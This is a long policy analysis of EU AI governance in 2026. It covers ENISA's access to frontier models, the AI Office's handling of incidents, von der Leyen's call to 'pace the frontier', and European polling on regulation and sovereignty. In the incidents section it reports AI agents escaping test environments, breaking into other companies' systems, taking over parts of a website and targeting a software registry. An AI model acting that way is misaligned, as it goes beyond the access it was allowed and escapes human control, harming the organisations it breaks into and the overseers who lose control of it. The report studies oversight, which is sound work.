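The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* uses the longer count, which starts in April, when Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos. This is how long Europeans knew about the technology before an EU agency could test it. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this period as five months of negotiations, but the article says the talks began in June.

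Two news reports count the EU's three-month wait for Mythos 5 from early June. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* counts from Anthropic's agreement to give ENISA access, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the model's release to selected partners. The negotiations lasted about three and a half months. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model.

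Anthropic was responsible for only part of the delay. In June, the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements at the European end, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American export controls then barred all foreigners for 18 days, and Techzine reports that after Washington lifted them, only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 at first. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, though it had released that model more widely and faced no comparable suspension.

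ENISA got access through negotiation. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". The power to demand access is in Article 92 and, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA. The Next Web and BDM link ENISA's access to Article 55, but that article sets out the developers' duties.

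The law may still have helped. While the talks were stuck in May, Regnier said the Commission would use the powers it was due to gain in August to get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP. Thirty members of Parliament from six political groups had called for ENISA to get access, and euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access for Europe. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, so it may have wanted to avoid becoming their first target. But it could equally have wanted European goodwill and customers, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

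The negotiated access is narrower than the law allows. Anthropic lets ENISA use the model only for defence, and ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, the version released on 1 September. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were active in the version ENISA is testing. Under Article 92, the AI Office could have specified the permitted use, the version and the safeguards itself.

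An order under Article 92 would have let the AI Office evaluate a model for safety, but many European politicians wanted banks and power companies to be able to use the model to find flaws in their own software. The article doesn't provide for that, so Europe needs a willing supplier, whether American or European.

The Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model out of Europe can argue that the AI Office has no right to see it. This legal gap gives the EU the least power over companies willing to do without European customers.

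### How the AI Office handled OpenAI's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, had left its test environment and broken into another company's computers. In September, it became public that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over parts of a German-language website and, in a separate incident, targeted a public software registry. Anthropic also admitted that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

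Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the first incidents before the public knew. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be roughly right if OpenAI warned the AI Office only shortly before it published the post.

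The Commission's language sharpened as more cases emerged. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September, Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

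These requests became public ten weeks after the AI Office's powers began. That is slow compared with frontier AI, since OpenAI released a new flagship model in the meantime, but it isn't slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under its 2022 law on online platforms within months, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

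The incidents also exposed weaknesses in the law. The Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had formally reported the July break-in but neither of the other two incidents. (When asked about the website, Regnier said the Commission had received a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).) Outside researchers revealed the registry incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of an attempted attack.

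The other weakness is an exemption for research. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover what developers do while testing their models. This argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, and weaker here because OpenAI's flagship model was involved in the July break-in and the Act's duties on such models were already in force. But if the lawyers are right, a company could cause serious harm with an internal model, and the AI Office would have to wait until the model went on sale to act.

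### Is writing rules a form of control?

In Tech Policy Press, the researchers Igor Sevenard and Richard Cook argue that Europe has mistaken its power to write rules for power over the technology. They say control comes from chips, cheap electricity, data centres and well-paid specialists, none of which laws can create. They add that a Europe dependent on American models has no means of retaliating, because cutting itself off would mostly hurt Europeans. In their view, Brussels already expects to be vulnerable to decisions made elsewhere. They cite the Commission's cybersecurity action plan of July 2026, which promises fallback measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model.

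The Mythos case supports much of this. ENISA waited for months, an American order interrupted the process, and Anthropic decided which version Europe would get.

But this argument is about access to AI, and it is weaker when applied to safety rules. The EU fined Google without having a European search engine of similar size. It needed a law, a market that Google wanted to stay in, and officials who could prove a breach. Fining a developer that gives the AI Office false answers should require the same things. Having a European frontier model would not have shown the AI Office what OpenAI's agents were doing, and it would not protect steelmakers from tariffs. Sevenard and Cook also want fewer regulations so that Europe can build faster. If the duties on frontier models were among those removed, Europe might be in a stronger position to enforce safety rules but no longer have those duties to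 enforce.

European AI models would help the Commission most when it wants to withdraw a model that many Europeans rely on, because users would lose less if they had a European one to switch to. They could also switch to another American model or an open-weight model, so a European alternative would be useful but isn't necessary for enforcement.

Europe needs the capacity to test models more urgently than the capacity to build them. Techzine reports that the Commission, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. With enough staff, such a platform would have removed one of the obstacles in June at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The Commission estimates in its action plan that building Europe's own frontier capacity would cost hundreds of billions of euros.

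The opposite claim, that enforcement is the form of sovereignty Europe already has, is right about legal authority. In the summer, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the credibility of the whole system depended on penalties. But the claim is wrong if it treats having a power as the same as using it, because a company that expects letters but no penalties will behave much as it would without the law.

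Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to neglect biological risks only because the first visible incidents involved hacking. The six months end in early February 2027. Binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic by then, or a fine for an incomplete answer, would be much better evidence of European sovereignty than Regnier's warning about recalls.

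## Why did the Commission president back slowing frontier AI, and what followed?

On 16 September 2026, five days after Regnier told developers to get their house in order, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to help them "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. A year earlier she had presented European AI as essential to independence. The best-supported explanation for the change is that the heads of leading American AI companies had just called for a slowdown. By early December her safety promises had produced few visible results, while plans for computing power and industrial AI came with dates and, in some cases, sums of money.

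### The speeches of 2025 and 2026

Each September, the Commission president gives the European Parliament a State of the Union speech about the year ahead. In the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2025), she declared "Europe's Independence Moment" and listed control over technology among its aims. She planned to meet the heads of large European technology companies later that day and receive their pledge to invest in Europe's "tech sovereignty".

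Independence was still the main theme a year later. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans". But *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports a major shift in how she described AI.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | European AI is "essential for our future independence" | Europe can gain the most from AI without developing "the frontier technology" |
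| Risks in the passage on AI | None | Hacking "on a level we never thought possible", escaping agents and self-improving models |
| Computing power | "Massively investing" in gigafactories | "We have already done a lot" |
| Companies she planned to meet | European technology companies, that day | The main frontier laboratories, no date |
| Savings from simplifying EU law | €8 billion a year | About €17 billion a year |

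Her position on capacity shifted less than it appears in the first row. In 2025 she wanted European AI for industry, healthcare and defence, but did not say it had to be the best in the world. The contrast is sharper with her speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where she said "global leadership is still up for grabs", according to Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*.

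The rest of the Commission had not clearly given up on frontier AI either. Its cybersecurity plan of July 2026 called for sovereign frontier capabilities. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a review of its second year in office, the Commission still names AI first among the industries of tomorrow that Europe can lead.

### What she offered the laboratories

The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called on competing laboratories to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and ask Washington for an exemption from competition law so that they could coordinate.

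Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Zuckerberg argued that the risk of large liability claims already gives laboratories an incentive to train models safely.

Von der Leyen was particularly worried about what she called "self-recursive models", AI systems that help build more capable ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people may have too little time to find and fix problems. She offered to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", but did not propose a speed limit, a pause or a new law.

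The Commission could support those efforts through competition law. EU law also prohibits agreements between competitors to limit technical development, and the Commission enforces it, so Amodei's plan would need some legal protection in Brussels as well as Washington. The Commission could tell laboratories which forms of cooperation it would accept. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the list of initiatives published with the speech, does not mention this. The Commission can also act without the laboratories' goodwill, since the AI Office can already ask them how they assess the risk of losing control of a model.

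### Why did she change her message?

Von der Leyen explained her support for slowing frontier AI by pointing to AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She also said that company leaders wanted to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she told Parliament.

The timing suggests that the company leaders mattered more than the incidents, at least for von der Leyen's choice of words. OpenAI had disclosed its first break-in in July, yet on 27 August she called AI "an economic and technological battle", as The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports. Twenty days later she used Amodei's phrase, four days after he published it. The comparison is imperfect because her August audience was French business leaders, who had come to hear about the economy. More incidents also became public in September, and the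 Commission was already taking a harder line before Amodei's essay, since Regnier's warning came a day earlier.

In July the Commission estimated that building Europe's own frontier capacity would cost hundreds of billions of euros. This gives von der Leyen a good reason to say that Europe can profit from AI without developing the best models. She was already moving that way in August, when she said European businesses were adopting AI about as fast as American ones and should now turn their data and research into an economic advantage. But cost doesn't explain why she wanted the frontier to slow down, since someone who plans to buy AI from others could just as easily want better models sooner.

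There is little evidence that the June suspension led von der Leyen to back slowing frontier AI. Five days after Washington cut off Anthropic's newest models, she told Amodei and other leaders at the G7 summit that the EU and the United States should be "strong partners in AI". She added that it was in both sides' interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. She was asking for access, and the suspension would have been a better argument for building European models than for saying that Europe could do without them.

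The suspension may have had more to do with von der Leyen's choice of partners. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in June that it showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Carney attended the September speech, in which von der Leyen proposed a technology alliance with Canada and closer work on AI safety.

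Europe would lose little from a slowdown, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American. Europe's own developers are behind the frontier, and a pause there would give them time to catch up. This makes the policy attractive to someone who cares about sovereignty, but no public evidence shows that von der Leyen reasoned this way. This motive also can't explain the timing of her support, because Europe would have lost just as little in 2025.

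Backing a slowdown had become politically easier. A European regulator who asked American companies to slow down in 2025 would have looked hostile to them. In September 2026, von der Leyen could say she was helping three of the industry's best-known leaders do what they wanted. Her position still had some drawbacks. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had shown little interest in the executives' warnings, and its headline describes her as opposing him. A slowdown would also delay better models for the European businesses she wanted to profit from them.

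### How people received the speech

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed how directly the Commission president spoke about cyberattacks, autonomous agents and self-improving systems. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for what to do if developers cannot show that a system is under meaningful human control.

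The first and third gaps are the most serious. Under the code of practice, each company decides how much risk is too much. If a model exceeds that limit, the Commission can keep it off the European market, but it can't stop the company from developing it further in California. The code requires independent evaluation in most cases, though the company chooses the evaluators.

Cori Crider, the executive director of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked "hearing Amodei's 'pace the frontier' rhetoric being copied almost wholesale". She also complained that Europeans know they need their own infrastructure but "behave as if we have to advance through Big Tech". Her worry is reasonable, because a leading AI company may benefit if everyone agrees to hold their positions, though Amodei could still be right about the danger. But von der Leyen copied the part of his proposal that is hardest to check.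 Outsiders can see whether a company has let evaluators in, whereas "pacing" could describe almost any release schedule.

Nicole Lemke, a senior policy researcher at interface, thought the invitation showed that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. She agreed that Europe doesn't have to win the race to build larger models, but warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. In her view, Europe therefore needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any lead in applying AI. Her argument is a problem for von der Leyen's division of labour, in which others build frontier AI while Europe uses it and helps govern it. If engineers learn to test frontier models partly by building them, Europe may find it harder to use and help govern these models without doing some of the building itself.

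Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". In the same speech, she called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and boasted of savings from simplification. This is a contradiction for digital rules in general, but the omnibus left the duties on frontier models almost untouched, and those duties are the guardrails most relevant to the dangers she described.

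Members of Parliament were divided. In Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. That objection is stronger against a slowdown than against the AI Act's safety duties. The duties apply when a company wants to sell a model in Europe, so the EU can withhold access to its market. A slowdown has to happen earlier, inside laboratories that the EU can't inspect, and possibly during research that the Act doesn't cover.

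### Did the talks with laboratories and partners happen?

Von der Leyen did not say when she would meet the laboratories or which companies she would invite, as Stanciuc noted on the day. By early December there were no known press reports that the meeting had taken place. The Commission was in contact with the laboratories in other ways. In October, for example, the AI Office made formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had legal force, unlike an invitation to a discussion.

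She also promised to "team up" with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) presents this as a pledge of closer cooperation, but in its list of initiatives the Commission promises only to "continue working" with partners and gives no deadline, budget or responsible body. It is unclear whether the three governments have since agreed on anything more specific. They would have good reason to, because Britain has more testers and the EU has the legal power to demand a model.

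Others kept pushing for stronger rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls in October for a law on AI liability, including liability for harm caused during testing. Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025. Such a law would test Zuckerberg's argument, since liability encourages caution only if victims can win in court. In November, the Commission's independent ethics advisers published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on governing AI for safety, security and human agency, but the advisers can only make recommendations.

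### What EU leaders discussed in Dublin

The heads of the EU's 27 governments held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch of Mistral was due to speak as a guest about Europe's position in AI, and Geoffrey Hinton about safety, cybersecurity and jobs. The two had taken opposite sides in the 2023 argument over regulating models.

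Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the summit's agenda put competitiveness first. The war in Ukraine also took up part of the meeting. That morning, Euronews ran the headline *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026).

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes what the leaders said afterwards. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as European Council president, called for faster adoption of AI, fewer critical dependencies and more investment. Von der Leyen said that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty, almost ten times the digital part of the proposed Competitiveness Fund, and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. President Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. That meeting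 was set within weeks, while the frontier laboratories still had no date or place for theirs.

On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said that the leaders would discuss AI again in February 2027 and that its effects on society would be a central theme of a social summit later that year.

The meeting was informal, so none of this is binding. The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, not a budget, and the member states were still arguing over how much to spend on competitiveness. Still, the leaders discussed sums and projects for building capacity, while their talk of safety was mainly about holding further discussions.

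### The promised industrial AI initiatives

In September, the European Commission promised to present "game changing initiatives" for industrial AI in November, covering health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. It chose these fields because it sees great potential for industrial AI there and Europe has the data. It planned to invite member states, members of Parliament, industry and entrepreneurs to join.

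This fits von der Leyen's claim that Europe can profit from AI that others develop, because a hospital or a factory can use a model it did not train. The Commission's plans for computing power fit less well with her call to slow frontier AI. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple computing capacity within the EU, Soares and Jahangir report. Developers could rent some of that capacity to train larger models.

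| Promise | Deadline or target | Publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with frontier laboratories | None | No reports that it happened |
| Work on evaluation with Canada, the UK and others | None | No details in the Commission's list |
| Industrial AI initiatives | November 2026 | Five fields chosen |
| Seven gigafactories | Winners in early 2027 | Tender open, but some deadlines moved |

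More of the concrete measures supported capacity than safety. The main one was the gigafactory tender, though it had opened before the speech and is still far from producing working computers. This comparison somewhat understates safety measures, because a safety law was already in force. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the most consequential safety measure of the autumn, and the Office could have sent them without the speech. When the leaders return to AI in February 2027, the Office will have had its enforcement powers for six months, so the leaders will be able to ask what the companies answered.

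## What do Europeans think, and do they see the two aims as rivals?

Most Europeans want careful regulation of AI, and most also want to depend less on foreign technology. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 made them choose between the two, or reported whether the people who want one also want the other.

The EU asks about both aims in the Digital Decade Eurobarometer, a yearly poll in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) gives the main results for 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) gives the wording of the question on AI rules. The interviews took place in February and March, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). YouGov's poll *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence?* covers regulation, and Scott's *Almost Two-Thirds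 of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a separate poll on American services. Luna's *The urgent need for Europe* (2026) describes a survey on both subjects by the Italian pollster SWG.

| When and where | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026, 27 EU countries | Should AI "be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers "face some constraints"? | 80% yes; 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible | The Brussels Times |
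| Same survey | Should the EU reduce its dependence on digital technology from non-EU countries? | 82% yes | European Commission |
| Autumn 2025, seven EU countries | Is it more important to regulate AI, "even if this slows down the development", or to let it develop freely? | 55–73% regulate; 11–20% develop freely | YouGov |
| 6–16 March 2026, over 1,000 people each in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain | Is it a good idea to replace American digital services with European ones? | Just over 60% good; 13% bad | Scott |
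| Late January 2026, 27 EU countries | How important is a European route to AI and cloud services? | 55% top priority | Luna |

The YouGov question on regulation is the most informative of these because its wording includes a downside. A majority in every country still favoured regulation. Earlier polls also suggest public support for AI rules. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found in April 2025 that citizens did not want governments to weaken them. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, 83% thought it important for public authorities to make AI respect people's rights and values, according to the Lisbon Council's *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies*.

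### How much would people give up for independence?

Fewer Europeans support digital independence when they would have to pay more for it. In the Eurobarometer, 82% want less dependence on foreign technologies, but only 58% would switch to an EU-based provider if it cost slightly more. Trindade Pereira (2026) reports in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* that willingness to switch ranged from 76% in Denmark to 35% in Estonia. Johan Linåker, a Swedish researcher quoted in the article, links Danish enthusiasm to American threats against Greenland and thinks people in some eastern European countries see digital tools as ordinary commodities.

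Many people also doubt that a switch is possible. In the March poll, 41% called it unrealistic and 40% realistic. Germans were the most pessimistic, at 51%, although only 12% of them thought it was a bad idea.

YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) for April contains the least encouraging result for advocates of sovereignty. YouGov asked five national samples of just over 1,000 people what mattered most in choosing a technology provider, and let them pick two answers. Between 4% and 14% picked a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, compared with 40–45% for price and 27–54% for data security. The client appears to have been BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, which would have welcomed this result. But the question seems fair, and it is closer to how people shop than asking whether independence is a good thing.

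In the Eurobarometer, people who would switch to a European provider gave security and reliability (50%) and better protection of personal data (49%) as their main reasons. If they mostly want protection, support for sovereignty and support for AI rules probably come partly from the same distrust of large technology companies.

*Searching for European Alternatives* looks at people who take the idea more seriously, analysing over 700 comments (about 51,000 words) from discussions of switching software on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers. Commenters were willing to put up with less capable software for political reasons, which the study calls "digital patriotism". However, they were mainly developers and business owners who had chosen to join these discussions. Their willingness to use a clumsier email program is also weak evidence that a company would give up a frontier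 model for a weaker European one.

### What people mean by AI safety

The surveys provide much less evidence about catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that when the Eurobarometer asked what held people back from using AI, the most common answers were privacy or data protection (39%), wrong information (36%) and ethical problems or misuse (32%). In the SWG survey, people's main worries were fake news and realistic fake videos. None of these published results covers biological weapons or loss of control.

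Jobs also matter to public views on AI regulation. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, surveyed people in 11 countries in spring 2024 and found majority support in every country for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom.

Many Europeans have no firm view of AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In continental Europe, 35% said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% in Britain and 50% in the United States. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know.

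So the 80% who want careful regulation may not all support the AI Act's duties on frontier models. Someone worried about deepfakes might be satisfied with the omnibus's ban on fake intimate images and might not notice if legislators weakened Article 55. Someone who has never thought about loss of control might want strict rules once they had, and the polls can't be used to tell these people apart.

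### Did opinion change after June 2026?

No known poll asked the same question before and after the US government suspended access to Anthropic's models. The Commission published the Eurobarometer on 17 June, five days after the suspension began, but the interviews had ended months earlier, so the results do not show how Europeans reacted to the suspension.

Later polls asked other questions. In July, four in ten Europeans opposed an EU tax on the largest technology companies (Torbidoni, *Four in ten Europeans oppose the EU tax*, 2026). Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) covers a December poll, but most Europeans already felt that way in April, when 84% of respondents to a Politico poll distrusted American companies with their data and 93% distrusted Chinese ones (TechCentral.ie). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* dates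 from September, when warnings from inside the AI industry had revived debate over its risks. Those warnings are a likelier cause of the increased worry than an export control that had ended in June.

The June suspension may have had little room to change minds about American power. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) found that in May nearly three in four Europeans already thought the EU should "go its own way" from the United States. *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (longform.social, 2026) reports that in a January SWG poll, 86% thought the US was likely to restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59% called this a real and concrete risk. The 59% figure had more room to rise, so repeating that question would be a cheap way to measure the suspension's effect. SWG should first remove the description of a cut-off as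 "causing unimaginable damage", which appears in the question as Luna quotes it, because it probably pushed people towards calling the risk serious.

### Officials and companies

There is no comparable poll of officials, but their documents and decisions give some idea of their priorities. *Searching for European Alternatives* also lists 22 decisions by European public bodies, from 2005 to 2025, to move away from the leading software products or formats. Digital sovereignty was a stated reason for one of the 15 decisions before 2020 and six of the seven since. Cost was a reason for ten of the earlier decisions and three of the later ones.

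This is fairly good evidence that officials now explain their choices differently, but weaker evidence that their motives changed, since a city that wants cheaper office software can now give sovereignty as the reason. The study picked prominent cases from press reports and government websites, so the proportions may not hold for all public bodies. Most of the decisions concern office software and operating systems, and none concerns a frontier model.

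*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines how international bodies define successful AI. The researchers collected 13 documents from 2018 to 2025, eight from the EU and the rest from bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations. A legal researcher coded six by hand, and software searched all 13 for recurring topics. The team combined the results into 157 concepts, grouped into ten themes. They concluded that policy should move beyond general principles and close gaps in accountability along the chain of companies that build and use AI.

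The analysis is little help in judging whether sovereignty displaces safety. The eight EU documents are guidelines from an expert group on trustworthy AI, and the AI Act with its own guidelines. They leave out the gigafactory plans and the sovereignty package, so they will naturally make the EU look more interested in trustworthy AI than in computing power. The collection also covers AI in general, and the duties on frontier models are a small part of it.

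The Commission presents public opinion as support for everything it is doing. Its June report says that around four in five Europeans support EU-owned AI tools and want careful regulation "even if this slows down developers". But the question on regulation mentioned only "some constraints", and The Brussels Times puts support for European-owned AI tools at 74%. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026) says that an overwhelming majority "rank" digital policy as a top priority. In fact, 79% agreed that it should be a priority, which is much easier to say without having to rank it against other policies.

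Some officials describe enforcing EU law as defending sovereignty. When Washington attacked the EU's laws on online content and digital markets in 2025, the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said "We are going to defend our sovereignty", according to Euronews' *Europeans want tougher EU enforcement of Big Tech* (2025). The public seems to agree. In a poll covered by that article, only 7% of people in France, 8% in Germany and 9% in Spain thought the EU was enforcing its technology laws too strictly. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) for January, between 60% and 78% of people in each of five countries wanted further action against Elon Musk's platform X if it did not correct its breaches of EU law. Groups campaigning against Big Tech commissioned the first poll and apparently the second. Both polls concern online platforms, but they are the best sign that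 Europeans would support fining an American AI developer.

Companies' views are less clear. The consulting firm BCG and the data provider Statista surveyed European companies in April and May 2026. BCG's *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy* reports broad agreement that sovereignty matters but a "structurally fragmented picture" beyond that. BCG advises companies on AI sovereignty, so it has an interest in finding that the subject matters.

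### Can two popular aims still compete?

Judging by the Eurobarometer, most Europeans support both aims rather than one or the other. In the survey, 18% did not say that the EU should reduce its dependence, and 20% did not choose careful regulation. Even if these groups did not overlap, they would total only 38%, so at least 62% gave both answers, assuming everyone was asked both questions.

But one aim can crowd out the other even when the same people support both, just as governments have to choose between lower taxes and better hospitals although most voters want both. A person who wants both independence and strict rules might accept a weaker rule after hearing that a strict one could ruin Mistral. Ministers may also spend their limited time on whichever aim voters would punish them for neglecting, and we can't identify that aim from a survey question that lets people support everything.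 Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience" issue, meaning that few people base their vote on it, which leaves politicians a lot of freedom.

The SWG survey has the closest thing to a question about both aims. Six in ten Europeans agreed with a statement that rules and principles are Europe's real strength in technology, and that the race of countries such as the United States is "unregulated and irresponsible". That suggests many people don't believe Europe has to give up its rules to catch up. However, the statement combines praise for Europe with criticism of America, so someone may agree with it for either reason. It also covers privacy and platform laws, not just the AI Act. The share of respondents who both agreed with it and made European AI a top priority could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

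Publishing the correlation between survey answers on digital sovereignty and on AI safety regulation would help show whether Europeans see the two aims as rivals, but it would not settle the question. Distrust of American companies could lead the same people to favour both aims, even if hearing a sovereignty argument made them less willing to accept a particular safety rule.

### An experiment that could test it

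To find out, researchers would need to give randomly chosen people different arguments and then ask them all about the same rule. Sacchi and Buzzelli did something similar with descriptions of AI's effects on jobs. Support for strict regulation of workplace AI was highest when they described job losses that brought companies no extra profit, and fell sharply when they described new jobs alongside the losses. The description changed the answers of people on both the left and the right. Arguments can evidently change opinions about AI rules a good deal, at least in a survey.

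The experiment needs two versions of the sovereignty argument, because hoping for a European champion and wanting authority over foreign companies could have opposite effects on people's support for safety regulation.

| Group | What people read first |
|---|---|
| Champion | Europe needs its own frontier AI, and its developers are much smaller than their American rivals |
| Authority | American companies and the US government make decisions about AI that Europeans have to live with |
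| Safety | A very capable model could help criminals attack hospitals or escape its developer's control |
| Comparison | Nothing |

Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 10, a rule requiring developers of the most capable AI models, European or foreign, to let independent experts test a model before its release. A lower average score in the champion group than in the comparison group would be direct evidence of crowding out among voters. A higher score in the authority group would show that sovereignty can also build support. The safety group would show how far any argument can move people, making a small effect in the other groups easier to judge.

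Researchers could add a second question asking people to divide €100 million between computing centres and the testing of dangerous models. This would show how people weigh the two aims when both compete for the same money, which rating a single rule cannot show.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a rough formula is:

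people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, detecting a difference of a quarter of a point between groups requires 16 × (2.5/0.25)² = 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups. That is less than half the size of the Mandate survey. Comparing countries would take more people, since each country would need its own groups of about 1,600.

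Reading one paragraph on a screen is much weaker exposure than months of lobbying and news, and its effect may fade within days. The experiment would also test voters, while ministers made the concessions of 2023 after hearing the argument directly from the companies. Researchers could put the same questions to parliamentary staff and national officials, but there are too few of them for a study to detect a small effect.

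## Can the same projects serve both sovereignty and safety?

If one project could deliver both independence and safety, voters who want both would not have to choose. Researchers, think tanks and companies have proposed four main kinds of project. Shared testing of models is the cheapest and fits safety best, but it does little to secure Europe's supply of AI. Open-weight models put the two aims in conflict once the models are capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody can recall a model after it is published.

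| | Access and protection | "CERN for AI" | Coalition for testing | European open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it would build | Data centres for foreign developers, and stronger defences | A public laboratory | Shared test sites and incident warnings | Models anyone can download |
| Estimated cost | €1.3 trillion, partly from foreign investors | €30–35 billion over three years | Perhaps €15 million in the first year | The developer's training costs |
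| Who would control it | Developers, under contracts with host governments | The EU, member countries and partners | Member governments | The developer until release, then nobody |
| Effect on risk | Limits damage, but may speed up AI | Supports safety research, but may add a competitor | Finds dangers earlier | Allows scrutiny, but prevents recall |
| Done by December 2026 | A computing target and a cybersecurity plan | Smaller initiatives | A promise to cooperate | Mistral publishes some of its models |

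### Buying access and preparing for shocks

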